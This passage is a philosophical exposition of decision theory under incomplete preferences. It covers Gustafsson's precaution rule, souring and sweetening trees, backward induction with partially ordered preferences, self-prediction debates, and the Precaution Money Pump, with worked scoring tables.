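Gustafsson states a dominance rule and a precaution rule, which are equivalent if preferences are complete. They can differ when preferences are incomplete, because one outcome can then be neither worse than another nor at least as preferable. The dominance rule forbids nothing in either tree, because the agent finds neither A nor B at least as preferable as the other. The rule could require keeping A in the souring tree only if the agent found A at least as preferable as B, and going on in the sweetening tree only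 if the agent found B at least as preferable as A.

Precaution requires the agent to keep A in the souring tree, because the agent prefers A to A− and does not prefer A− or B to A. In the sweetening tree, it requires the agent to go on, because the agent prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A to either A+ or B. The agent ends up with A in the first tree and with A+ or B in the second, and none of these is dominated. Precaution does not depend on how likely each later choice is, so it forbids going on in the souring tree even if the agent is certain it would take B. Gustafsson defends this verdict with a separate argument.

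Gustafsson also discusses **self-regulation**, which requires the agent to avoid, if it can, any option from which permissible later choices could lead to an outcome it would reject in a direct choice among the outcomes of all its plans. In the souring tree, the agent would reject A−, so it must keep A. In the sweetening tree, it would reject A, so it must go on.

These verdicts match those of precaution, but self-regulation also counts plans that the agent would not carry out. In the pump where the exploiter offers X− first, self-regulation requires the agent to refuse, because X− is worse than X. But if the agent refuses and then chooses rationally, it will end up with Y, which it disprefers to X−. Gustafsson objects to self-regulation mainly because it conflicts with the argument by contradiction for accepting X−.

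| Rule | First choice in the souring tree | First choice in the sweetening tree | Dominated outcomes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some-continuation | Either | Go on | A− |
| Every-continuation | Either | Either | A− in the souring tree, A in the sweetening tree |
| Worst-case, as stated | No verdict | No verdict | Not settled |
| Lowest score at each weight | Keep A | Either | A in the sweetening tree |
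| Highest score at each weight | Either | Go on | A− |
| Lottery, with a fair coin | Either | Either | A− in the souring tree, A in the sweetening tree |
| Dominance | Either | Either | A− in the souring tree, A in the sweetening tree |
| Precaution | Keep A | Go on | None |
| Self-regulation | Keep A | Go on | None |

Even precaution and self-regulation don't prevent a soured outcome in the tree where the agent first takes A or B and may then swap that option for a soured version of the other. Any rule for the first choice has to allow at least one of A and B, and the agent may swap after taking either.

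### Step-by-step solutions and whole plans

Another approach works backwards with plans instead of predicted outcomes. Nathan Huntley and Matthias Troffaes studied when this gives the same answer as comparing all the plans at once. They also studied a stricter kind of agreement, in which the best plans for a whole tree, restricted to any later part that they reach, are exactly the best plans for that part alone.

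Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, call this stricter property subtree perfectness. Suppose someone can have scones now or choose later between cake and ice cream, and the only acceptable plan is to wait and have ice cream. Subtree perfectness requires that ice cream also be the only acceptable option when the choice is just between cake and ice cream.

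One of their examples of failure has the structure of the souring tree. Applied to the whole tree, maximality rules out the plan for A−, but applied to the second choice alone, it allows A−. Huntley and Troffaes prove that a choice rule has subtree perfectness in every tree only if its choices follow a complete and transitive ranking. Two further conditions are also needed:

- The rule must not distinguish between options that agree in every situation that is still possible.
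- Its verdicts on what to do if an event happens must not depend on what the agent would get if the event did not happen.

An agent with gaps between A and B and between B and A−, as in the souring tree, cannot meet the ranking condition without going beyond its preferences. If it may choose either option whenever it has a gap, a ranking would have to put A level with B, B level with A−, and A above A−, which is impossible.

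In *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011), Huntley and Troffaes eliminate plans step by step. They start at the last choices and discard the plans that the choice rule rejects there. At each earlier point, they combine the surviving plans and apply the rule again. In the souring tree, the agent can take A or go on to choose between A− and B. The plans for A− and B both survive at the second choice. At the first choice, the plan for A is also available, so the rule rejects the plan for A− and keeps those for A and B. In the sweetening tree, which has A+ in place of A−, the plans for A+ and B survive. Applying maximality to all three plans at once gives the same results in both trees.

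The two methods agree in every tree if the choice rule meets certain conditions. The main one is path independence, which means that choosing from a large set gives the same result as first choosing within smaller groups and then choosing among the winners. Maximality meets all the conditions, as does E-admissibility, which allows an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability function in a set. Γ-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected value over such a set is highest. It does not meet all the conditions, and working backwards with it can select a single plan that is inferior to another. Since Γ-maximin ranks all options and maximality can leave some unranked against each other, completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this weaker kind of agreement.

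Huntley and Troffaes illustrate the method with a walker in the Lake District who is deciding whether to take a waterproof. Taking it is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry, and leaving it behind is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. The walker can also buy a newspaper with a forecast, at a cost of c. With a single probability function, buying the paper is best if c is below 1.2. Huntley and Troffaes then replace that function with a set of functions, each mixing nine parts of the original with one part of any other.

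The walker starts with six plans. If the paper forecasts rain, taking the waterproof is better under every function in the set, and if it forecasts dry weather, leaving it is better under every function. This eliminates three of the four plans that involve buying the paper. Without the paper, neither taking nor leaving the waterproof is better under every function, so both plans remain. When the walker compares the remaining three plans, buying the paper is the only permissible one if c is below 0.58. If c is above 1.58, the walker should not buy the paper and may either take or leave the waterproof. At prices in between, all three plans are permissible.

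Other work extends these methods. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2011) compares six criteria for selecting strategies when some are incomparable in expected utility. *An axiomatic framework for influence diagram computation with partially ordered preferences* (Wilson and Marinescu) shows that eliminating variables one at a time can find the best expected utilities when utilities are only partly ordered, for example because the agent has several objectives.

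None of these procedures makes the later choice easier to predict. Huntley and Troffaes assume that the agent picks one of the surviving plans and resolves to follow it. A resolute chooser would keep to that plan, but an agent that reconsiders along the way is a naive chooser and can still end up with A− in the souring tree.

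## Predicting one's own arbitrary choice

At the first choice in the souring tree, a sophisticated chooser can infer from its preferences only that it would later take either A− or B. To make a more specific prediction, it needs other evidence, such as a known habit or a record of similar choices.

There may not always be another source. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent's choice is sometimes unpredictable even given full information about the agent and its circumstances, and even if the agent doesn't use a random procedure. Choices across a preference gap are an obvious place to look for examples.

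### What the agent may believe

Let p be the probability that the agent will take A− if it goes on. An agent that knows how it settles such choices can set p at 0 or 1, but it has to describe its habit carefully. Suppose it always keeps what it holds unless it prefers what is on offer. If the offers are B for A and then A− for B, it will hold B at the second choice and keep it, so p is 0. If the offers are A− for A and then B for A−, it will hold A− and keep it, so p is 1. The prediction rests on the agent's psychology, not its rationality, because taking the other option would not violate any preference.

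An agent without a fixed habit might give p an intermediate value, perhaps because it has taken the A-type option in three of its last ten choices of this kind. Going on is then a lottery, so the earlier calculation for the lottery rule applies. At a weight of 0.4, going on scores 6 − 2.4p and keeping A scores 4. At a weight of 0.6, going on scores 4 + 1.4p and keeping A scores 6. The agent therefore has a gap between the two options when p is below 5/6 and prefers to keep A when p is above 5/6.

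Under this result, an agent may go on even if it expects to end up with A−, which is worse than what it has, with probability 0.8. At a weight of 0.4, B is worth 2 points more than A, and A− is worth only 0.4 points less than A, so a small chance of B makes up for a large chance of A−.

A worse souring lowers the threshold, but not by much. If A− were (7, 0) instead of (9, 0), the agent would have to keep A when p is above 5/8. The threshold falls to 3/5 as A−'s first score falls to 6⅔. Below that score, the agent prefers B to A− at every weight, and the second choice is no longer open. So in this example, an agent that thinks it is at least as likely to take B as A− never has to keep A, however large the souring.

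The agent's credence about its later choice may be imprecise. Suppose it can say only that p is between 0.5 and 0.9. If it prefers one option to another only when the first scores higher at every weight and every probability in the range, it has a preferential gap between keeping A and going on, so it may go on. It would have to keep A only if the whole range were above 5/6. If it instead compares the options' lowest scores over the range, one weight at a time, it must keep A because the top of the range is above 5/6.

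An agent with no evidence might let p range from 0 to 1. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, represents radical uncertainty this way and distinguishes it from giving two possibilities equal probability. If p is 1/2, the agent may go on under either method, but if p ranges from 0 to 1, it must keep A if it compares options by their lowest scores.

An agent with no credence has an empty set of probabilities, rather than a set containing all of them. It can't prefer whichever option scores higher at every probability in the set, because each option would trivially pass that test against the other. It needs a rule that compares the possible outcomes directly, such as precaution.

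### Whether deliberation rules out prediction

Some philosophers think agents should have no credences about the options they are choosing between. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz separates a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent does not assign probability one or zero to any of its options, from a strong thesis, that it assigns them no probabilities at all. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended versions of the strong thesis.

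One of Spohn's arguments assumes that an agent's probability for something should show in the bets it would accept. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, an agent would do some act only if it gained more than 4 by doing so. A bet on the act that costs 10 and pays 15 brings a gain of 5, so the agent should take the bet and do the act. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize but brings a gain of only 2, so the agent should decline it. Since the agent's choice depends only on the size of the gain, and not on the ratio that normally determines whether a bet is worth taking at a given probability, we can't infer a probability from its bets.

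Rabinowicz replies that the agent should take the first bet only if it is sure enough that it would then do the act, and being certain of this conflicts with the weak thesis. He accepts a revised version of the argument. Offering an agent a bet on its own act can make the act more likely, so we can't infer from its response what probability it assigned to the act before the offer. He concludes that betting behaviour doesn't always match an agent's probabilities, not that the agent has none.

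Levi's argument also uses bets. Suppose an agent that prefers a to b is offered a bet that pays a prize if it chooses a. It can take the bet and choose a, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If its probability for choosing a matches the price it would pay, it must be certain that it will choose a. On Levi's view, an agent that is certain it won't choose b no longer has b as an option. All its remaining options would then be rational, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out.

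Rabinowicz objects that an agent can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them considered separately. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that this doubt is out of place, because taking the bet and choosing a is itself one of the agent's options. If the agent considers the bet separately, it is no longer deliberating about the act, and Levi then allows it to have a precise or imprecise credence about the act.

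Levi's argument implies very little about a choice between A− and B. Rabinowicz pointed out that if two options are equally good, the argument seems to give each of them probability 1, which is incoherent. Levi answers that only the claim that the agent will choose one or the other gets probability 1. By the same reasoning, an agent with a gap should be certain that it will take A− or B, but the argument does not assign a probability to either option alone. Giving each a probability of 1/2 also does not remove either from the agent's options. The worry that credences would leave the principles of choice with nothing to rule out therefore has little force where both options are permissible anyway, although Levi's general prohibition still covers these choices.

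Levi thinks credences about one's own options are useless in deliberation, though he does not claim that they are always incoherent. He agrees with Spohn, who argued that an agent chooses the act it likes most, however probable that act is. Rabinowicz replies that uselessness would not be a reason to give these credences up, and that they may have uses. An agent might spend less time on an unattractive option that it thinks it is unlikely to choose. Its changing inclinations might also affect what it should do. In one standard example, Death is waiting in one of two towns and is good at predicting where people go, so the more someone leans towards one town, the more reason they have to choose the other.

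Other replies target the link between belief and betting, or the thesis as a whole. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce argued that Levi's case depends on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and that agency itself requires beliefs about one's own acts. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejected the main arguments for the thesis and proposed several uses for credences about one's own acts. Liu and Price defend the thesis against him, basing it on what philosophers call the transparency of an agent's reflection on its own present states of mind.

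The disagreement is partly about what the thesis says. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova describes supporters of the thesis as denying that a deliberating agent may rationally take predictions of its choice into account. Hájek reads the thesis as denying that the agent may rationally have credences about its options. Levi is closer to the first reading, since he allows that the agent might have such credences as long as it doesn't use them to calculate expected values.

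### Whether the thesis reaches later choices

To decide whether to go on in the souring tree, a sophisticated chooser needs to predict what it would do afterwards. Spohn's charge of uselessness doesn't apply to this prediction, because the value of going on depends on p, even though knowing p may not help the agent choose between A− and B when it gets there.

Levi thought that an agent can predict its later choices the way it predicts other people's. In 1978 Spohn seemed open to extending the thesis to later choices, but by 1999 he allowed agents to have probabilities for them. Frederic Schick extended the weak thesis to later choices, because an agent can already agonize over a choice it expects to face.

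Rabinowicz objects that Schick's extension would sometimes make backward induction impossible. He describes a game in which the first player can stop and give both players 9, or pass. The second player can then stop and give both 0, or pass back, in which case the first player chooses between 0 for both and 10 for both. The first player should pass at the start only if it expects the second player to pass back and expects to choose 10 itself. Its own choice is easier to predict here than in the souring tree, because it prefers 10 to 0 and can base the prediction on that preference.

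There is a complication, because the strong thesis also covers any event whose probability depends on what the agent does now. Ending up with A− is such an event, since it can happen only if the agent goes on:

P(ends up with A−) = p × P(goes on).

If p is 1/2 and the agent has a credence of 1/4 that it will end up with A−, then it must have a credence of 1/2 that it will go on, which is a credence about the choice it is making. The strong thesis therefore forbids the agent from having both p and a credence that it will end up with A−.

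As Rabinowicz points out, the strong thesis excludes only unconditional probabilities for one's acts, so it allows p, the probability of taking A− *if* the agent goes on. The calculation with the 5/6 threshold uses only p. So an agent can accept everything Levi and the later Spohn say about its present options and still treat going on as a lottery.

The agent has to give up the prediction itself once it reaches the second choice, because A− and B are then its present options. Rabinowicz finds this odd, since the agent may still remember the evidence on which it based p. One could explain it by supposing that the part of the mind that forms beliefs keeps the prediction but doesn't pass it to the part that chooses. For the souring tree it makes no difference which account is right, because the agent uses the prediction only before the second choice.

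Levi also holds that his thesis rules out treating a series of choices as equivalent to a single choice among plans, as many decision theorists do. The souring tree shows why it might. An agent choosing among plans treats A− and B as options it can select now, whereas a sophisticated chooser has to predict which it will select later. Peter Hammond had used the equivalence to argue that rational agents must rank all their options. Levi thinks that conflicting values and indeterminate probabilities can make it rational not to, so he counts the failure of the equivalence in favour of incomplete rankings. That failure removes one argument for completeness, but it gives the agent no way to determine p.

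### Incomplete or indeterminate preferences

The effect of predicting one's own choice also depends on why the agent doesn't rank A− against B. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) discusses someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law, who may reasonably not want to judge either at least as preferred as the other. This person's preferences may be incomplete, or they may be complete but indeterminate, in which case the person prefers one career or is indifferent, but nothing settles which. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate.

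The two-criteria example can illustrate both interpretations. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, the whole range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 represents its view, and it has a gap wherever different weights rank two options differently. If its preferences are complete but indeterminate, a single weight represents its view, but which weight is unsettled. In that case, the agent can use backward induction separately for each weight.

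| Weight on the first criterion | Ranking, best first | What backward induction recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | B, A, A− | Go on and take B |
| Between 0.5 and about 0.526 | A, B, A− | Keep A |
| Above about 0.526 | A, A−, B | Keep A |

There is no weight at which an agent should go on and then take A−. Taking A− is the mistake if the weight is below 0.5, going on is the mistake if it is above 0.526, and both are mistakes if it is in between. An agent with indeterminate preferences that takes both steps has therefore certainly made a mistake, although it may be unsettled which step was wrong. An agent with incomplete preferences that follows maximality makes no mistake at the second choice, and whether it makes one at the first depends on the rule it uses there.

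An agent with indeterminate preferences can also predict that it will take whichever option it prefers, even if it can't say which option that is. In the sweetening tree, this prediction is enough to settle the first choice. The agent prefers A+ to A at every weight, so at every weight it should go on and then take A+ or B. In the souring tree, different weights favor different first choices, so the prediction doesn't settle whether to go on. The agent also can't use it to work out what it will actually do at the second choice if its preference is still unsettled then. For that, it needs to know its own habits, just as an agent with a gap does.

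### Doing without probabilities

In the sweetening tree, going on leads either to A+, which is better than A, or to B, which is not worse than A. It might therefore seem that the agent should go on however likely each outcome is, even if it can't put a number on p. This suggests a general principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another if the first lottery's outcome is never worse and is sometimes better, where a gap counts as not worse.

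Thornley argued against this principle in a forum exchange. Let A be a career as an accountant, A+ the same career with one more dollar in salary, and B a career as a musician. Someone could reasonably have no preference between A for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B. The same is true in the two-criteria example, where the lottery is worth (1.1, 9). At a weight of 0.4, the lottery scores 5.84 and A scores 4, but at a weight of 0.6, the lottery scores 4.26 and A scores 6. An agent who keeps A gives up a small chance of a small improvement, but also avoids a large chance of an outcome that is worse in one respect the agent cares about.

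His other argument is that the principle leads to cyclic preferences. Let B+ be a sweetening of B, with scores of (0, 11), and suppose each lottery gives its two outcomes an equal chance. The principle then requires all of these preferences:

- B over a lottery between B− and A+, because B is better than B− and not worse than A+.
- That lottery over A, because A+ is better than A and B− is not worse.
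- A over a lottery between A− and B+, because A is better than A− and not worse than B+.
- That lottery over B, because B+ is better than B and A− is not worse.

The last preference leads back to B. Changing the probabilities doesn't prevent this, because the principle doesn't depend on them. Thornley accepts a weaker principle, which requires preferring one lottery to another only if its outcome is always at least as preferable and sometimes preferred. It doesn't apply to any of the four comparisons, because each involves a gap.

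In the exchange, Thornley's opponent held that choices along the way should follow from preferences between final outcomes, without new preferences between lotteries. Thornley replied that the probabilities of those outcomes can matter too. The cycle is a strong reason to agree with Thornley, at least for anyone who accepts the case against cyclic preferences.

Precaution has a similar weakness. The cycle doesn't refute it directly, because precaution is a rule for choosing rather than a principle about preferences between lotteries. But it also ignores probabilities, and it reaches the same four verdicts if each lottery is replaced with a later choice by the agent. Suppose the agent can take A, take B, go on to a choice between B− and A+, or go on to a choice between A− and B+. For each option, the table gives the scores if the agent would settle the later choice with a fair coin, and the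 alternative that leads precaution to forbid that option.

| First choice | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | Precaution forbids it because of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B | 6.0 | 4.0 | Going on to A− or B+ |
| Go on to B− or A+ | 4.9 | 5.1 | Taking B |
| Take A | 4.0 | 6.0 | Going on to B− or A+ |
| Go on to A− or B+ | 5.1 | 4.9 | Taking A |

Precaution forbids every option, so the agent can't follow it. The lottery rule allows all four, because none scores higher than another at both weights. It can't produce a cycle of this kind, because scoring higher at every weight is a transitive relation. Self-regulation also allows all four. It forbids options that could lead to an outcome the agent wouldn't accept in a direct choice among all the outcomes, but only when the agent can avoid such options. Here the agent would accept only A+ and B+, and every first choice could lead to something else.

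A defender of precaution could retreat to a narrower rule that Gustafsson also states in *Money-Pump Arguments*. It applies when the agent can either take a prospect or go on to a choice between a souring of that prospect and something the agent doesn't prefer to the original. Applied to each pair of the four options, this rule forbids going on to the choice between B− and A+, because B is available, and to the choice between A− and B+, because A is available. The agent may still take A or B. Gustafsson's argument against preference gaps needs only this narrower rule, so the four-way conflict counts against precaution as a general rule but doesn't undermine that argument.

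## Precaution and the trade it forces

Gustafsson calls the narrower rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent knows the whole tree and can either take a prospect X or go on to a choice between Y and a souring of X. The rule requires the agent to take X if it prefers X to the souring and does not prefer Y to the souring. The condition on Y excludes trees in which the agent would be sure to pass over the souring.

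*Money-Pump Arguments* derives this rule from four premises and then uses it to build a forcing money pump against agents with preference gaps. Gustafsson needs a forcing pump because the agent can avoid the loss in the souring tree.

### The derivation

The four premises are:

- Separability: what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.
- The single-souring premise: an agent that knows the tree violates a requirement of rationality if it passes up X, goes on, and then takes a souring of X.
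- Decomposition: if an agent's credences and preferences are not irrational, but its sequence of choices violates a requirement of rationality, then at least one of those choices is irrational.
- Independence: whether an option is rational, and whether the agent's credences and preferences are rational when it faces that option, does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

Suppose an agent goes on in the souring tree and violates no requirement of rationality. If it took A− at the second choice, its earlier credences and preferences would be unchanged, so by independence they would still be rational. By the single-souring premise, the sequence as a whole would be irrational, so by decomposition one of the two choices would be irrational. By separability, it would not be the second choice, since the agent does not prefer B to A−. Going on would therefore be irrational. But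 by independence, whether going on is rational can't depend on what the agent does next, so going on is irrational even if the agent then takes B.

Gustafsson supports the verdict against the first choice by asking which choice the agent would regret. An agent that ends up with A− has reason to regret turning down A, but not B, which it doesn't prefer to A−. He uses the same point against Loomes and Sugden, who argued in 1987 that agents can avoid money pumps by not paying for something they would regret having turned down for free. At the second choice, the agent knows it won't regret turning down B, so the wish to avoid regret gives it no reason to refuse A−.

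### Whether the rejected option still counts

Someone who accepts the other premises could still argue that the second choice was irrational, for example by appealing to forward induction, in which an agent reasons on the assumption that its past choices were rational. It would have been irrational to give up A in order to get A−, so an agent that assumes it gave up A rationally must now take B.

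Gustafsson replies that the rejected A is a sunk cost. The agent can't get A back, and it gains nothing by making its earlier choice look reasonable. In game theory, forward induction usually concerns other players' past moves, which matter because they help a player predict what those players will do next. An agent's own past moves could likewise help it predict its later ones, but at the last choice it has no later moves to predict.

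The charge of honouring sunk costs is less serious here than usual. Someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket does something they would rather not do. An agent that refuses A− because it gave up A takes B instead, and it does not prefer A− to B. Its preferences permit either option, so it can base the choice on its past without acting against them. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies separability as the critical assumption that even the sophisticated choosers in Gustafsson's book share.

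However, the derivation needs only a weak form of separability. It requires that taking A− is not irrational, but the agent may still consider its past. An agent might habitually refuse anything worse than what it has given up, and still not be irrational when it breaks the habit. To block the derivation, one has to hold that breaking the habit would be irrational. Some defenders of resolute choice hold this, and Gustafsson argues against them separately.

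### Whether the sequence is irrational

The single-souring premise extends the Principle of Unexploitability, which Gustafsson treats as the main assumption of all money-pump arguments. Suppose an agent knows its decision problem and could get X by refusing all of an exploiter's offers, and only one available plan amounts to refusing them all. Under the principle, the agent must not follow another available plan that ends in a souring of X if it prefers X to that souring. The idea is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free.

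In the souring tree, the agent starts with A, so this principle already rules out ending up with A−. The single-souring premise is broader because it rules out passing up A and then taking A− even if the agent would have ended up with B by refusing every offer.

A critic can question whether the agent pays knowingly, because it never knows that it is getting A− while A is still available. At the first choice, it can still keep A, but although it knows the tree, it doesn't know that it will take the path to A−. At the second, it knows that taking A− will leave it with A−, but it can no longer keep A. In the pump against cyclic preferences where the exploiter offers X− first, by contrast, the agent accepts X− while it holds X, so the principle about paying knowingly is much easier to accept there than in the souring tree.

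Gustafsson could answer that the same agent makes both choices, so ending up with A− is not like losing a bet on a coin toss. That explains why the outcome seems careless, but it doesn't show that an agent who gave up A, reasonably expecting to get B, acted irrationally.

### Whether an irrational sequence needs an irrational step

Gustafsson supports decomposition by pointing out that an agent never chooses a sequence all at once. If a requirement ruled out a sequence but none of the agent's choices, credences or preferences at any moment along the way, it could never guide the agent away from completing the sequence. If it instead guided the agent at the end, by making the final step irrational, then the sequence would contain an irrational step and decomposition would hold.

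A similar principle about acts within a single choice does have counterexamples. Suppose someone can do either, both or neither of two things, where doing exactly one is best, doing neither is worse and doing both is worst. If they will do neither, then doing either one alone would be an improvement, although doing both is forbidden. Gustafsson notes that such examples don't work when one choice comes after the other, because by the second choice the person knows whether they have done the first thing.

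Rabinowicz meant his example of an agent undecided between two rankings as a counterexample to decomposition. He judged the sequence of trades irrational but each trade acceptable. Gustafsson objects that the agent in this example judges the first trade myopically. Rabinowicz then suggested, in a personal communication, that the agent could have a high but mistaken credence that it will take B. Gustafsson answers that the irrationality of the sequence would still not guide the agent away from it at any moment.

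This answer protects decomposition, but the amended example suggests another way to do so. If the agent had good grounds for expecting to take B, one can say that it acted on a reasonable but mistaken prediction, and that neither the steps nor the sequence was irrational. On this view, decomposition is true, and the single-souring premise is false for agents with such grounds.

### Later choices and the agent that is certain of B

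Independence is probably the hardest of the four premises to reject, although Gustafsson once held a view that conflicts with it. In 2016 he argued that going on is irrational if the agent then takes A−, but permissible if it then takes B. Bader suggested much the same in 2019. Gustafsson now thinks it implausible that the rationality of a choice could depend on something that hasn't happened yet. The older view would also be of little use at the first choice, because the agent would have to wait to learn whether it was choosing rationally.

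Independence still allows an agent's *credences* about its later choices to affect what it should do now. It is therefore compatible with backward induction, which relies on predictions of those choices and not on the choices themselves.

An agent may be certain that it will take B, for instance because it knows it follows a fixed rule for settling choices where it has a gap. Precaution forbids going on even then, although going on seems to be just a way of exchanging A for B, which the agent's preferences allow.

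Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about the agent's credences, so its premises should be no less plausible when the agent is certain of B. He also suggests why the verdict seems wrong. People may be thinking that an agent that is certain it will follow a rule would be irrational to break it. This assumption would block the argument, but it contradicts separability.

The first reply isn't convincing on its own. A general premise can seem plausible until someone finds a counterexample, and the certain agent may be a counterexample to the single-souring premise. Gustafsson also grants that credences about later choices can affect whether an option is rational, so he needs to explain why they make no difference here.

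The diagnosis doesn't fit every version of the objection either. An agent can be certain that it will take B without thinking that A− would be irrational, just as someone can be certain of ordering coffee without thinking it irrational to order tea. Going on looks reasonable because the agent will take B, and that is compatible with separability. The objection helps only agents with good evidence about their own habits, but those agents are enough to cast doubt on a rule meant to hold for everyone.

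### Precautionary backward induction

The precaution rule introduced earlier is Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction, which applies to trees of any shape. It forbids an option if one of its permissible outcomes is worse than some permissible outcome of the alternative, unless the alternative also has a permissible outcome worse than one of the option's. The rule covers only the outcomes of plans that the agent can intentionally follow.

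The argument for this rule is shorter, and Gustafsson calls it slightly less conclusive. In the souring tree, going on could lead to a worse outcome but not to a better one.

Whether going on has an upside depends on how "upside" is defined. In the two-criteria example, the agent does not prefer B to A on balance, but B scores higher than A at some of the weights, so it would be odd to say that the chance of getting B offers the agent nothing.

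Another objection is that the rule protects the agent from something it already controls. The agent could go on to the second choice and refuse A− there, so it is hard to see why it should avoid that choice altogether. Gustafsson can reply that once A is gone, the agent has no reason to refuse A−, so it can't count on refusing it. This reply again depends on separability, and it is weaker against an agent that knows its own habits.

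### Why the dual-souring tree does not force a loss

Precaution doesn't help in the tree where the agent first takes A or B and may then swap that option for a soured version of the other. Gustafsson calls this tree the Dual-Souring Money Pump and credits it to Hammond (1988). Each first choice could lead to an outcome worse than a permissible outcome of the other choice, so precaution forbids neither.

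The tree still isn't a forcing pump, because nothing requires the agent to swap. Like the souring tree, it would also be an unreliable way to make money, because an agent that starts with A may end up with B. Even B− is not clearly a loss from A, since there is a gap between the two. Only an agent that ends up with A− has paid for something it already had.

One could argue that this doesn't matter, because getting B− when B was available is bad enough. Gustafsson rejects a similar objection about a tree for cyclic preferences, because of the infinite series of offers mentioned earlier. He wants a case where the agent must pay for what it already has.

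### The Precaution Money Pump

For such a case, he needs a gap between A and B that survives two sourings of A and one of B. The gap survives a souring of one option by his stipulation about gaps, and a souring of the other by his symmetry assumption. Since there is also a gap between A− and B, he can apply the same reasoning again to get A−−.

One might object that some prospects have no sourings. For example, someone might have a gap between existing and never existing, and it is hard to see how never existing could be made slightly worse. Gustafsson sets these cases aside by restricting the theory to prospects whose outcomes could occur in some decision problem the agent might face.

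In the pump, the agent holds A, and the exploiter offers it A−, then A−−, then B, then B−. The series ends when the agent accepts an offer, and if it refuses all four, it keeps A. Suppose A is an apple, B is an orange, and each minus sign stands for a payment of ten cents. If the agent accepts the first offer, it pays the exploiter ten cents, keeps the apple, and receives no further offers.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What precaution requires |
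|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− | It gets the second offer | Accept |
| Second | A−− | It gets the third offer | Either |
| Third | B | It gets the fourth offer | Accept |
| Fourth | B− | It keeps A | Either |

The reasoning runs backwards from the fourth offer:

- At the fourth offer, the agent has a gap between A and B−, so it may do either.
- At the third, refusing could lead to B−, which is worse than B. It could also lead to A, but the agent does not prefer A to B. Precaution therefore requires it to accept B.
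- At the second, refusing would now lead to B. The agent has a gap between A−− and B, so it may do either.
- At the first, refusing could lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which the agent does not prefer to A−. Precaution requires it to accept A−.

The agent pays ten cents for an apple that it could have kept by refusing four times. Although it doesn't prefer B to A, it rules out keeping A at the third offer because that would require going on to the fourth, where it might take B− instead.

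The exploitation depends on the last offer, although the agent never reaches it. Suppose the exploiter stopped after offering B. Then the agent could permissibly choose either A or B at the third offer. Refusing A−− at the second offer could lead only to A, which the agent prefers to A−−, or to B, which it does not find worse than A−−. Precaution would therefore require it to refuse A−−, and for the same reason to refuse A− at the first offer. The agent would end up with A or B and lose nothing.

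This pump is not BI-terminating, because the agent may refuse the second offer and then face the third. Even so, Gustafsson can avoid assuming that the agent would trust itself after a mistake. He again argues by contradiction:

- Suppose the agent could reach all four offers without a mistake. It would then expect that it might take B− at the fourth, so refusing the third would be a mistake.
- Suppose it could reach the first three without a mistake. By the previous step, it would take B at the third, so it might either accept or refuse A−− at the second. Refusing the first would then risk A−− instead of A−, which precaution forbids, so that would be a mistake.
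- Suppose it could reach the second without a mistake. By the previous step, refusing the second would be a mistake, so the agent would take A−−. But it prefers A− to A−−, so refusing the first would be a mistake too.

The agent must therefore accept A− at once. If its preferential gaps persist when the options differ by small amounts of money, a longer version of the pump can cost it far more. In that version, the agent first chooses between paying a large sum to be rid of the exploiter and facing a long series of these pumps with gradually smaller payments.

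An agent without gaps would not pay. In the two-criteria example, if the weight on the first criterion is fixed below 0.5, the agent refuses A− and A−− and takes B. If it is fixed above 0.5, the agent refuses every offer and keeps A. This supports Gustafsson's claim that the gaps are responsible for the payment, at least for an agent that follows precaution.

### What forces the payment

The argument is most open to challenge at the third offer, because the Principle of Unexploitability does not apply there. An agent that refuses B and then takes B− has not paid for something it would have kept by refusing every offer, since it would then have kept A. To require the agent to take B, Gustafsson needs the broader single-souring premise that it is irrational to miss B and end up with B−, even though the agent was only offered B and never had it.

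That premise is in some tension with his claim elsewhere that getting a souring of something one could have had is not always a sign of irrationality. The two are consistent, because his reason for that claim comes from infinite series, and the premise covers only a simple tree with two choices. Still, someone who objects only to paying for what one already holds could accept Unexploitability and reject the step that makes the agent take B.

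Gustafsson notes that he could drop the single-souring, decomposition and independence premises if he assumed Minimal Unidimensional Precaution directly. The argument would be shorter, but it would give anyone who doubts that principle no reason to accept it.

An agent that treats its later choices as a lottery is also not forced to pay in the pump. Suppose it would settle the fourth offer with a fair coin. In the two-criteria example, refusing B is then worth (5, 4.5). With a weight of 0.4 on the first criterion, refusing scores 4.7 and taking B scores 6. With a weight of 0.6, refusing scores 4.8 and taking B scores 4. Neither option scores higher at both weights, so the agent has a preferential gap between them and may refuse. It would have to take B only if the probability of its taking B− at the fourth offer were above 5/6.

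The next table extends the calculation to an agent that would settle every later offer with a fair coin.

| Offer | Accept, w = 0.4 | Refuse, w = 0.4 | Accept, w = 0.6 | Refuse, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: A− | 3.6 | 4.275 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Second: A−− | 3.2 | 5.35 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Third: B | 6.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Fourth: B− | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

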